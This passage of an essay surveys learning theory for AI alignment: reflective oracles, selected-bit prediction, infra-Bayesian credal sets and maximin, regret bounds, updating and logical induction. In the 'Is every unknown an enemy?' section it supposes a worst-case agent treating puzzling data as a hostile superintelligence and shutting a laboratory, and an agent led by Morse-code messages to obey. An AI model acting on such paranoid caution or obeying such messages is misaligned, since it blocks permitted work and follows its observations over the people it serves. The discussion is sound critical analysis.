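A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned that assumption with an example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The learner knows that an unknown function gives either the size of a graph's largest clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of its largest independent set, a set in which no two points are joined. Both are NP-hard to compute, so no efficient learner can simulate either hypothesis on large graphs in general. But if the learner can choose which graph to ask about, it can ask about n points that are all joined to each other.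 The largest clique has n points and the largest independent set has one, so a single answer identifies the function. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole class of hypotheses rather than on how complex each one is.

The example also shows that the essay's definition of irreflexivity is too strong. Under that definition, an agent cannot *specify* a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than itself, but the six-word phrase "the size of the largest clique" specifies one.

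Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, learners can rarely learn a class that contains hypotheses they can't evaluate. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that any class could include an exact description of the real universe, be feasible to learn, and be specified by designers who don't already know everything about the universe. We need learning algorithms because we don't know most of what we want the agent to know, and writing in even what we do know would take too much work. The class therefore has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

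This reply is a judgement of plausibility, and it weakens the conclusion from "an agent cannot" to "an agent almost certainly will not". The example also seems less contrived to me than Kosoy suggests. Physicists came to accept quantum mechanics largely because of systems simple enough to calculate, such as the hydrogen atom, and they believe it also governs large molecules that nobody can calculate exactly. Testing the theory on hydrogen is much like asking about the one graph whose answer is obvious. But the example leaves out what the learner does next. After its one question, it knows the right function but still can't work out the number for the next large graph, and an agent usually needs such answers to act.

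In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy gives a more careful version of premise 3 that starts from action. A realistic agent can't make optimal decisions for a prior over all computable environments. It can typically come close only if each hypothesis in its prior has a nearly optimal policy that is feasible to find, which usually means that the hypothesis is also feasible to simulate. Once the prior contains only such hypotheses, there is no longer any reason to assume that the true environment is among them. Kosoy's "usually" allows for degenerate cases in which acting well is easy although simulation is hard. For example, if a machine pays a dollar for each pull of its left lever while its screen shows the largest cliques of enormous graphs, an agent can play well without predicting the screen.

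In a larger concession in the same article, Kosoy describes "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and observe the outputs, and which have beliefs about what programs will output as well as about the outside world. Such an agent can hold the hypothesis that the world behaves like a certain program without being able to run that program to the end, because it can be uncertain about the output. Kosoy writes that as long as the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. In principle, this avoids nonrealizability for the external world. The agent still can't have a fully correct hypothesis about computations, because the truth about what all programs output is uncomputable, but it may be able to address this remaining problem by running more programs.

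### What an oracle changes

Reflective oracles remove the obstacle differently. Leike and colleagues showed that these oracles put the agent and its environment on the same level of computability, and that their random answers block the diagonal argument. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agents themselves. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent can treat what it learns about itself as evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can reason that the copy will choose as it does, which gives it grounds to cooperate. The prior covers every computable universe and favours simple ones.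 Meulemans and colleagues show that, with reflective oracles, the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, with the learning agents in it. For idealized agents, this is a counterexample to the conclusion of the infra-Bayesian argument.

Reflective oracles work because the inequality T + R ≤ T no longer applies. A program with an oracle only has to write down its question, however long the computation it asks about would take, whereas a bounded agent also has to compute the answer. Demski and Garrabrant note that reflective-oracle agents know all the consequences of their own beliefs, which an agent with limited time cannot. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. But they count its unbounded computation as a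 serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. That isn't surprising, since it is hard to see what an agent with unlimited computing power would gain from a faster version of itself.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* is an early attempt to define an oracle that needs less computation and is reliable only about fast programs. The obvious definition fails when the time limit depends on the length of the input. A program can then query the oracle about itself with a longer input, which gives it a longer time limit, and repeat this until it has simulated any given halting program. The essay instead sets a budget that limits every later call in the chain. This makes the oracle computable, although a commenter noted that the existence proof was not yet rigorous.

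Even this oracle could solve an NP-hard problem in one step. A program can pick k points in a graph at random and check whether they form a clique. If it asks the oracle whether such a guess has more than zero probability of succeeding, the answer settles whether the graph contains a clique of size k, which is NP-hard to determine. By any known method, computing the oracle's answers would take far more time than running the programs that consult it, so a bounded agent would again be too small to supply its own oracle.

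In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that a shared oracle would require someone to coordinate the agents' design centrally. A single agent that models itself avoids this problem but still faces the computational demands.

### When a false hypothesis class does harm

So premise 3 probably holds for any machine anyone could build, at least if "evaluate" means producing exact forecasts in time to use them. How much this matters depends on what the agent needs to predict. Laplace's rule settled on a poor forecast for the alternating flips and never settled for the doubling blocks, but a learner with a richer hypothesis class may find the regularities it needs, even if it is wrong about the rest of the world.

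*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a sequence of bits in which each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be any sequence, even an uncomputable one. The pattern in the even bits is easy to learn. But if no computable distribution generates the whole sequence, the usual convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction doesn't apply. Many machine learning problems are similar. A program that learns to read handwriting sees an image, then the correct letter, then another image. A simple rule may lead from images to letters even if no computable distribution generates the images.

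A Bayesian can fail at this even with the pattern in their prior. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. According to one, all the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips. According to the other, all the odd bits are 0 and the even bits are coin flips. Now let every bit be 0. Just before each even bit, the data favour the second hypothesis by two to one, because it has predicted one more bit with certainty. The learner therefore gives the next even bit a probability of

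1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

of being 0, and this number is the same after a million bits. The claim that all even bits are 0 is true and had a prior probability of 1/2, but the learner never comes to believe it. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on the whole sequence, so the second hypothesis makes up on the odd bits for what it loses on the even ones.

A slightly corrected version of Solomonoff's prior doesn't have this problem with computable patterns. Let f be a computable rule that looks at the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains, and suppose its predictions are always right. Lattimore and colleagues proved that, on the bits f predicts, the probability that the corrected version assigns to the right answer tends to 1, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

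The proof concerns programs that agree with f up to some point and then get the next bit wrong. Since f is computable, a machine can detect the first mistake and stop the program there. Up to a constant factor, such programs therefore carry no more weight than programs that print the same string and halt. Changing the last bit of a string changes the weight of its print-and-halt programs by at most a constant factor. Along any infinite sequence, that weight becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with the same string. The programs that disagree with f therefore have a negligible share of the weight in the limit. For the claim about infinite sequences, the paper relies on an unpublished proof by other mathematicians, which Kosoy obtained from Lattimore and judged valid.

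The correction is needed because some programs stop or get stuck, so Solomonoff's mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending. It rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues show that without it there is a sequence of copied bits on which the probability of the right bit does not converge to 1. The failure is fairly mild, since the missing probability is on the sequence ending and the mixture still comes to favour the right bit overwhelmingly over the wrong one.

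These results are weaker than those for the realizable case. They give no rate of convergence, whereas a learner with the truth in its prior has a fixed limit on its excess loss. The theorem covers only deterministic patterns, and Lattimore and colleagues leave the stochastic case open. It also covers only predictions of the next bit given all earlier bits, so it doesn't imply that the learner now gives equal probabilities to two future bits that are certain to be equal. Kosoy proposes extending the result to stochastic patterns, to agents that act, and to resource-bounded versions of Solomonoff's prior. A bounded agent would need the last of these, because the predictor in the theorem is uncomputable.

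Adding hypotheses can also remove the guarantee. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits look like coin flips to every computable hypothesis. Add an uncomputable hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. Its weight relative to the others doubles with each odd bit. Now and then it gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, and when the bit turns out to be 1, its relative weight drops by a factor of about ten. The next four odd bits multiply that weight by 16, which more than makes up for the loss, so the hypothesis can repeat the mistake and still influence the learner. The learner's forecasts for the even bits will therefore keep going wrong forever.

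Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to an embedded agent, a version of AIXI that predicts a single sequence in which its own actions alternate with its observations. The process that chooses the actions is outside the agent's hypothesis class, so they treat the actions as the wild bits and ask whether the agent can still learn how its surroundings respond. An agent using the uncorrected mixture can fail even in a world that repeats each action back to it, though this failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions that the agent might never take. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether such an agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. With the corrected mixture, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, even though it has no true hypothesis about itself. The question remains open for stochastic environments here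 too.

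## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: sets of distributions in place of one true distribution

The corrected version of Solomonoff's prior eventually learns that every even bit is 0, but only through hypotheses that also predict the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian learner can hold the claim about the even bits without predicting the odd ones. It represents the claim as the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences that assign probability 1 to every even bit being 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are coin flips, in others they are all 1, and in others they follow a pattern no program can compute. The learner works with the property these distributions share, so it never has to evaluate them one by one.

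Such a set is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its limit points. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The hypothesis about the even bits is a partial hypothesis, since it constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent's uncertainty about the odd bits is Knightian, meaning that the agent has no single probability distribution for them.

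In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't just spread probability over the members of the set. Kosoy answered that averaging the members gives a single distribution with definite forecasts about the odd bits, which brings back the dogmatic belief in low computational complexity.

### Acting on a set

To act on a credal set C, an infra-Bayesian agent uses the maximin rule. It values each action a by the lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives it,

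V(a) = min over μ in C of E_μ[r(a)]

and picks the action with the highest value. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduces the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if a ball from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they pay less for bets on the unknown urn. No single probability p of red explains this, because the two bets on an urn are then worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn. If the agent instead holds that the probability of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximin rule values each bet on that urn at $40.

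Randomizing can help such an agent, although it never helps a Bayesian. Suppose you win $100 for guessing the colour of a ball from the unknown urn. Guessing either red or black guarantees only an expected $40, but tossing a fair coin to decide guarantees an expected $50 whatever the urn contains. Similarly, if an agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly and has only the hypothesis about the even bits, it can guess 0 on the even bits and toss a coin on the odd ones. This guarantees an expected 3/4 of a point per bit, whereas guessing the odd bits without randomizing could be wrong every time and so guarantees only 1/2.

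An agent usually has many partial hypotheses, so it gives each credal set Cᵢ a prior weight wᵢ and values a policy π at

Σ wᵢ · (min over μ in Cᵢ of E_μ[U | π])

where U is its utility. It averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and takes the worst case only within each one. If every set has a single member, this is ordinary Bayesian expected utility.

### A betting game

Proponents of infra-Bayesianism use a betting game to show how a single distribution can cost an agent money. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. An opponent called Omega chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A winning bet pays $1.10 and a losing bet costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he values a bet at

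1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = +0.05

and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob will say. If Bob would say yes to either question, Omega can do this:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A | +1.10 |
| yes | no | B | −1 |
| no | yes | A | −1 |
| no | no | A | −1 |

The four rows are equally likely, and Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions. His true expectation is

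1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

and Omega can do the same to any other fixed pair of bets. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every joint distribution in which the answers have the stated chances, with no constraint on how Omega picks the question. The table describes one member of this set. For every fixed pair of bets, some member gives an expectation of −0.475, while declining is worth 0 under all of them, so Ingrid declines.

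Declining is Ingrid's best choice only if she has no fair coin that Omega can't predict. If she chooses her bet by tossing such a coin, she wins half the time whichever question Omega asks, so the worst-case value of betting rises to +0.05 and maximin favors betting. Bob could protect himself with a coin too, but he sees no reason to, because he already values a fixed bet at +0.05.

Bob's loss also depends on his causal assumption that, once he has heard the question, the probability of each answer is the same whatever he bets. Under that assumption, either yes or no always has a probability of at least 1/2, so some bet is always worth at least $0.05, and no belief about how Omega chooses the question can stop him from betting. In fact, his bet and the answer are correlated, because Omega chose the question by predicting the bet. If Bob is disposed to say yes, the right answer is no three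 times out of four.

A Bayesian whose prior allows for this correlation can learn to decline the bets. The hypothesis "whatever I bet, I lose with probability 3/4" is very easy to compute, and an agent like AIXI has it in its prior. The hypothesis is causally odd, because it seems to make the answer depend on the bet, but its predictions are correct. If Bob starts by giving it a probability of 1% and plays repeatedly, considering only the value of the current round, each loss multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and each win halves them. He stops betting when its probability passes 2/21, or about 9.5%, which takes about 20 rounds on average and costs him about $9.

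Bob loses indefinitely because his prior is misspecified. He is certain of a false causal assumption, so the game doesn't show that every Bayesian must lose. Ingrid's advantage is that her one hypothesis covers every rule by which Omega might choose, including rules that let the player win the first thousand rounds and rules too complex for her to compute. Bob would need a separate hypothesis for each. But if Omega actually picks the question by tossing a coin, and Ingrid has no other hypothesis, she always declines to bet and forgoes $0.05 a round. If she also considers it possible that Omega's choice has nothing to do with her bets, she will bet in a single round only if that hypothesis has more than 19/21 of the weight, or about 90%.

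### The guarantee and its benchmark

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the guarantee precise for an agent that acts repeatedly. A hypothesis M gives each action a credal set of distributions over what the agent may observe next. The environment is consistent with M if, on every round, it uses a distribution in the set for the chosen action. Which distribution it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot can describe the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe what people do only with a set of distributions, partly because people react to what it did earlier.

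Let v(M) be the best worst-case reward per round under M, meaning the value of the action that the maximin rule picks. The agent's regret over T rounds is

T · v(M) − (expected total reward)

in the least favourable environment that is consistent with M. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall goes to zero. In that case, if the true environment is consistent with M, the agent eventually earns about v(M) per round or more. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent then does about as well as the highest v(M) among them.

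This benchmark is weaker than the one in ordinary learning theory, which compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. Suppose every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. The best policy earns a point on every bit, but an agent whose only hypothesis is that every even bit is 0 meets its guarantee by averaging 3/4 of a point per bit. Adding the hypothesis "every odd bit is 1" as a separate credal set doesn't raise the guarantee, since that hypothesis also has a value of 3/4. The guarantee rises to 1 only if the prior also contains the intersection of the two sets, in which both claims hold.

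Kosoy describes the weaker benchmark as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions. Learning theorists often use a stronger benchmark, comparing an agent in a changing environment with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier proof that, for some problems of the kind they study, regret against this stronger benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length. That result does not apply to the maximin benchmark.

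The guarantee still depends on a form of realizability, because it applies only if some credal set contains the truth. A prior that includes the set of all distributions always meets this condition. Including that set can also constrain the learner's policy, as an example from David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows. Suppose one of two actions always has a higher loss than the other, whatever the learner observes. The learner's hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each action has a fixed distribution of results. Its policy is to take the higher-loss action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and to take the lower-loss action forever after the first deviation. In any bandit the alternation almost certainly ends soon, so this policy has very low regret on every hypothesis. In an environment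 that does alternate, however, the learner takes the higher-loss action forever. Adding the set of all distributions to its hypotheses excludes this policy, because the lower-loss action has the better worst case, and low regret on the new hypothesis requires the learner to take it nearly all the time in every environment.

In most settings, though, an agent can't guarantee itself much reward against an environment that may do anything. To get a useful guarantee, it needs a credal set that is narrow enough to have a high value and still contains the truth. Choosing such a set is far easier than finding the true distribution, but the designer can still choose one that excludes the truth. For example, a single even bit that is 1 makes "every even bit is 0" false. A safer hypothesis is that each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before. This lowers the guaranteed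 reward only slightly.

### Updating without forgetting the other branches

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Kosoy told Filan that this is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent's choice after an observation can differ from the one it planned. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you get $100. Otherwise, you are told only that it isn't yellow, and you must bet on red or black, winning $100 if you are right.

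Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 in the worst case, where there are no yellow balls. The maximin rule therefore favours the plan to bet on black. Now you learn that the ball isn't yellow and update every distribution. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so you abandon your plan and bet on red.

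The plan worked because its two ways of winning balanced each other, since there are many yellow balls when there are few black ones. Updating each distribution separately discards the yellow branch, so a shortage of black balls then counts only as a loss.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps two things that Bayes' rule discards. For each member of the set, the agent doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and it stores a constant b, the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. It then chooses the action with the highest worst-case total of remaining expected utility plus b. Suppose the urn has k black balls and therefore 60 − k yellow ones. After hearing "not yellow", the agent values the two bets, in dollars, at

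red: 100 × 30/90 + 100 × (60 − k)/90

black: 100 × k/90 + 100 × (60 − k)/90

The second terms are the constant b. The value of red falls to $33 when k is 60, while the value of black is $67 for every k, so the agent bets on black as planned.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and economists had used sets of distributions before that. Infra-Bayesianism is new in combining these ideas with the theory of learning agents. The rule has a drawback that Bayes' rule doesn't, because b depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done in the other branches. Two agents with the same evidence and the same initial credal set can therefore reach different updated beliefs if their goals differ.

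Kosoy's example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1 million, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. Agreeing in advance to pay has an expected value of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, but an agent that hears "heads" and then ignores the tails branch will refuse.

The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction. Its credal set allows either prediction, and any outcome in which the prediction proves false counts as infinitely good, so the worst case is always a correct prediction. After heads, refusing is worth $0, because in the worst case Omega predicted a refusal. Paying is worth $499,950, because b now includes the half-chance of a million dollars, so the agent pays.

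Critics have objected that the infinite reward builds in the desired answer. In a version by Kosoy, a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention. This makes the infinite reward less arbitrary, but the method still depends on the prediction being tested. It fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem where Omega predicts what you would do on seeing a full box and leaves the box empty if it expects you to take both boxes. You then never see the full box, so nothing can prove the prediction false.

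### Traps and learnability

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies whose average regret goes to zero on every hypothesis in the class as the agent's lifetime grows. Matolcsi gives an example of a class with only two hypotheses that is not learnable. Under the first hypothesis, a certain first move leads to Heaven, where every later turn is as good as possible, and any other first move leads to Hell, where every turn is as bad as possible. Under the second, that move leads to Hell and any other leads to Heaven. Whatever the agent does first, it ends up in Hell under one of the hypotheses, and nothing it learns afterwards can help.

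A trap is an action with irrevocable consequences. As Matolcsi notes, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do when there may be traps, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to provide one. Both theories assume a learnable class, which usually means that no short series of mistakes does too much harm. Bandit problems meet this condition because nothing carries over from one round to the next, and so do worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

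This assumption matters a great deal for embedded agents because they can break their own hardware or get themselves switched off, possibly irreversibly, and using credal sets doesn't make such mistakes recoverable.

### Proved bounds

Kosoy proves bounds for bandits in which each action, or "arm", has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. The thesis gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema. The hypothesis says that their expected total number of trips is a constant, unknown to the city, but it doesn't restrict how the trips split between the two roads, which can change for any reason, including the lights themselves. In the worst case, all these drivers take the road with the longer wait, so the best worst-case plan gives both roads the same timing. To decide how long the lights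 should stay green, the city still has to learn the expected total and the traffic on a third road that crosses the other two.

The algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out. It optimistically picks the one with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to shorten the list. If the hypothesis is true, the algorithm earns at least that value. If rewards fall short, the outcomes eventually contradict the hypothesis and the algorithm drops it.

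For hypotheses that depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters, Kosoy proves that expected regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for ordinary bandits. The constant depends on the square of the number of parameters and on the geometry of the credal sets. Regret grows only as log N if there is a gap between the hypotheses, meaning that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, that arm's outcomes contradict the hypothesis by at least a fixed margin.

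These bounds require hypotheses stated as equations, such as "the expected total is θ". One-sided constraints like "at least θ" can be much harder to learn. Kosoy describes a family of them in D dimensions for which regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D is 21. This is a problem because a one-sided constraint is the natural way to express a regularity that holds approximately, such as the even bits being 0 at least 99% of the time.

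The paper by Appel and Kosoy shows that one-sided constraints are manageable if there are finitely many states and actions. An agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. For each step, state and action, a hypothesis gives a credal set for the reward and the next state. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

H √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. The paper also improves the bound for Kosoy's linear bandits, which now grows linearly with the number of parameters instead of quadratically. Every episode begins in the same state, so a mistake can't do damage beyond the episode in which it is made.

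Their algorithm makes forecasts using a kind of betting market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of a fixed pot of money, and the bettor gains if the market's forecasts stray from what a true hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the total money stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis can't keep profiting forever, because it would end up with more than the whole pot, so the forecasts must come to agree with that hypothesis. With n hypotheses, the total error, suitably measured, is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. This is close to the fixed bound on a Bayesian's total error when the truth is in the prior. Another bettor gains when the forecasts overestimate rewards, since a forecast can satisfy a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic.

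Appel and Kosoy also give a more general result about which classes are learnable at a rate of T^p for some p below 1. They define a quantity that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while several hypotheses still look nearly alike. No algorithm achieves such a rate if this quantity shrinks too slowly as the hypotheses become harder to tell apart, but their algorithm does if the quantity shrinks fast enough and good forecasts are available.

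None of these results limits the amount of computation. Kosoy's thesis does not analyze it, and Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not efficient. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T in that setting. This gap is serious because the theory began with a complaint about the amount of computation required.

### Is every unknown an enemy?

Readers of the original posts objected that an agent that plans for the worst will treat anything it doesn't understand as hostile. One imagined such an agent processing data from a puzzling physics experiment on a badly secured computer. The agent would assume that a hostile superintelligence was now running on the machine and might blow up the laboratory. Another pointed out that nobody chooses what to do by assuming the worst case, in which they have a stroke in the next few seconds.

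Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, it assumes the worst only about things it doesn't know and can't learn. Kosoy also describes the adversary in the mathematics as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard to model.

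The formula for combining hypotheses supports part of this reply. If a hypothesis says that disaster may strike whatever the agent does, it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and so doesn't affect the choice. The problem comes from hypotheses under which a precaution would help. Suppose shutting the laboratory lowers utility by 2, and one hypothesis allows a loss of 100 unless the laboratory is shut. An infra-Bayesian shuts it if this hypothesis has more than 2% of the weight. A Bayesian who gives the loss a one-in-ten chance under the same hypothesis would shut it only if the hypothesis had more than 20% of the weight. So the agent needn't be paranoid, but its caution depends heavily on which sets the designer includes and how much weight they get.

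Evidence can't refute a hypothesis that allows anything to happen. This does no harm in Kosoy's bandit algorithm, because the agent acts on the most promising hypothesis that evidence hasn't ruled out, and a very permissive one is rarely the most promising. But the agent has to try things to find out whether its optimism was justified, which is safe only if it can recover from mistakes. The physics laboratory is frightening because a hostile program might do something irreversible. The objection is therefore strongest in environments that may contain such traps, where the theory provides no guarantee.

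Matolcsi's criticism that the guarantees are too easy to satisfy seems stronger. In one of his examples, a Bayes-optimal agent's observations keep spelling out messages in Morse code. Each message promises a long run of good observations if, until a certain date, the agent takes an action it would otherwise avoid. The date passes without the reward, and a new message arrives with an apology and the same promise. With the wrong prior, the agent obeys for a large part of its life, although its actions have no effect on what it observes.

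The worst-case benchmark doesn't rule this out. Suppose an agent loses 1 point each turn it obeys the messages, nothing for ignoring them, and 2 points for each bad observation. Half of the observations are bad whatever it does, so an obedient agent loses an average of 2 points per turn. If its only true hypothesis is that anything may happen, the best worst-case plan is to ignore the messages, which also loses 2 points per turn if every observation is bad. The obedient agent therefore has no regret, even though it could halve its losses by ignoring the messages. It would have regret only if its prior also contained a sharper true hypothesis, such as "half of the observations in every block are good whatever I do".

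Matolcsi concludes that the general performance guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are so far "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory plausibly brings the problem closer to a solution. In a companion review, he questions the whole approach because even a complete theory of ideal agents might be of little use for understanding the first very powerful AI systems, which he expects to be a jumble of heuristics. He compares this to how little a better theory of rational choice would have helped British generals predict Napoleon.

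## How far the objection applies to logical induction

Logical induction, from which Appel and Kosoy's betting market partly derives, deals with uncertainty that reasoning alone could resolve. For example, anyone with enough time can calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, whereas reasoning alone can't reveal how a hidden coin landed. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit, because it requires that a statement be no more probable than anything it implies. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

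*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one, stated in terms of trading in a market.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day, the market sets a price for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover, called the "deductive process", outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

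A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden switch from buying to selling.

A trader may hold shares in sentences that the prover never settles, so it isn't obvious when the trader has made money. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every "world" that the published theorems still allow. A world labels each sentence true or false, and only has to agree with those theorems and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these valuations, across all days and the worlds allowed on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no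 upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the proof appears on day 100, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and its shares are worthless in any world where the sentence is false. On day 100 the proof rules out those worlds, so the trader's 100 shares are worth $100 and it is $50 ahead. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. If the proof never appeared, the trader's worst-case losses would grow forever, and its purchases wouldn't count as exploitation.

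Traders can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm starts from the problem of setting prices against a single trader. It looks for prices that stay the same under the rule

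new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered))

for every sentence the trader deals in. Adding shares to dollars is odd, but it works. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At those prices the trader leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can earn a profit in any world. For example, a trader that orders ½ − v shares at price v stops trading at 50 cents, while one that always orders a whole share pushes the price to $1. A computer can search for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so no more than $1 over all time.

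The algorithm merges all efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day. It scales back the orders of any trader whose losses could exceed a set budget, and it gives the traders weights that shrink fast enough to keep their combined losses below some limit L. Since the merged trader never gains more than $1, a member with weight w can never gain more than (1 + L)/w, so no member can exploit the market.

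### What the prices learn

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. The day-n price of the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program would take far longer than n days to finish. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences for less than $1 and profit once they were proved. The prices of the three separate outputs also approach a total of $1, even if nothing in the market indicates which output is right.

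*Logical Induction* uses an example with digits of π so remote that nobody could compute them in time. The nth sentence states that a certain digit is a 7, and the position of that digit grows with n as fast as the Ackermann function, which soon exceeds any number one could write out. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents, provided that the traders have no method for picking out digits among which sevens are unusually common or rare. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each day and eventually pay out only 10 cents per share on average. Once the prover reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

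The same method also handles a sequence similar to the doubling blocks that kept the predictions of Laplace's rule oscillating. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. The share of true sentences never settles. But traders learn whether a block's sentences are true only long afterwards, and if the digits are unpredictable, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. At times the market looks very badly calibrated, because it may have priced a billion sentences at 50 cents when nearly all of them were true.

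A sentence can also refer to its own price, for example by being true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market, so the definition requires orders to vary continuously with price. With that requirement, the price converges to 50 cents. Reflective oracles resolve the same kind of paradox with a probability of exactly 1/2. A logical inductor only approaches this value, but it needs no oracle.

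The market can also predict observations. Add symbols b₁, b₂ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one observed bit. If P∞(x) is the limiting price of the claim that the observations begin with the string x, and M is Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses, then for some constant C > 0,

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) ≥ C · w(μ) · μ(x)

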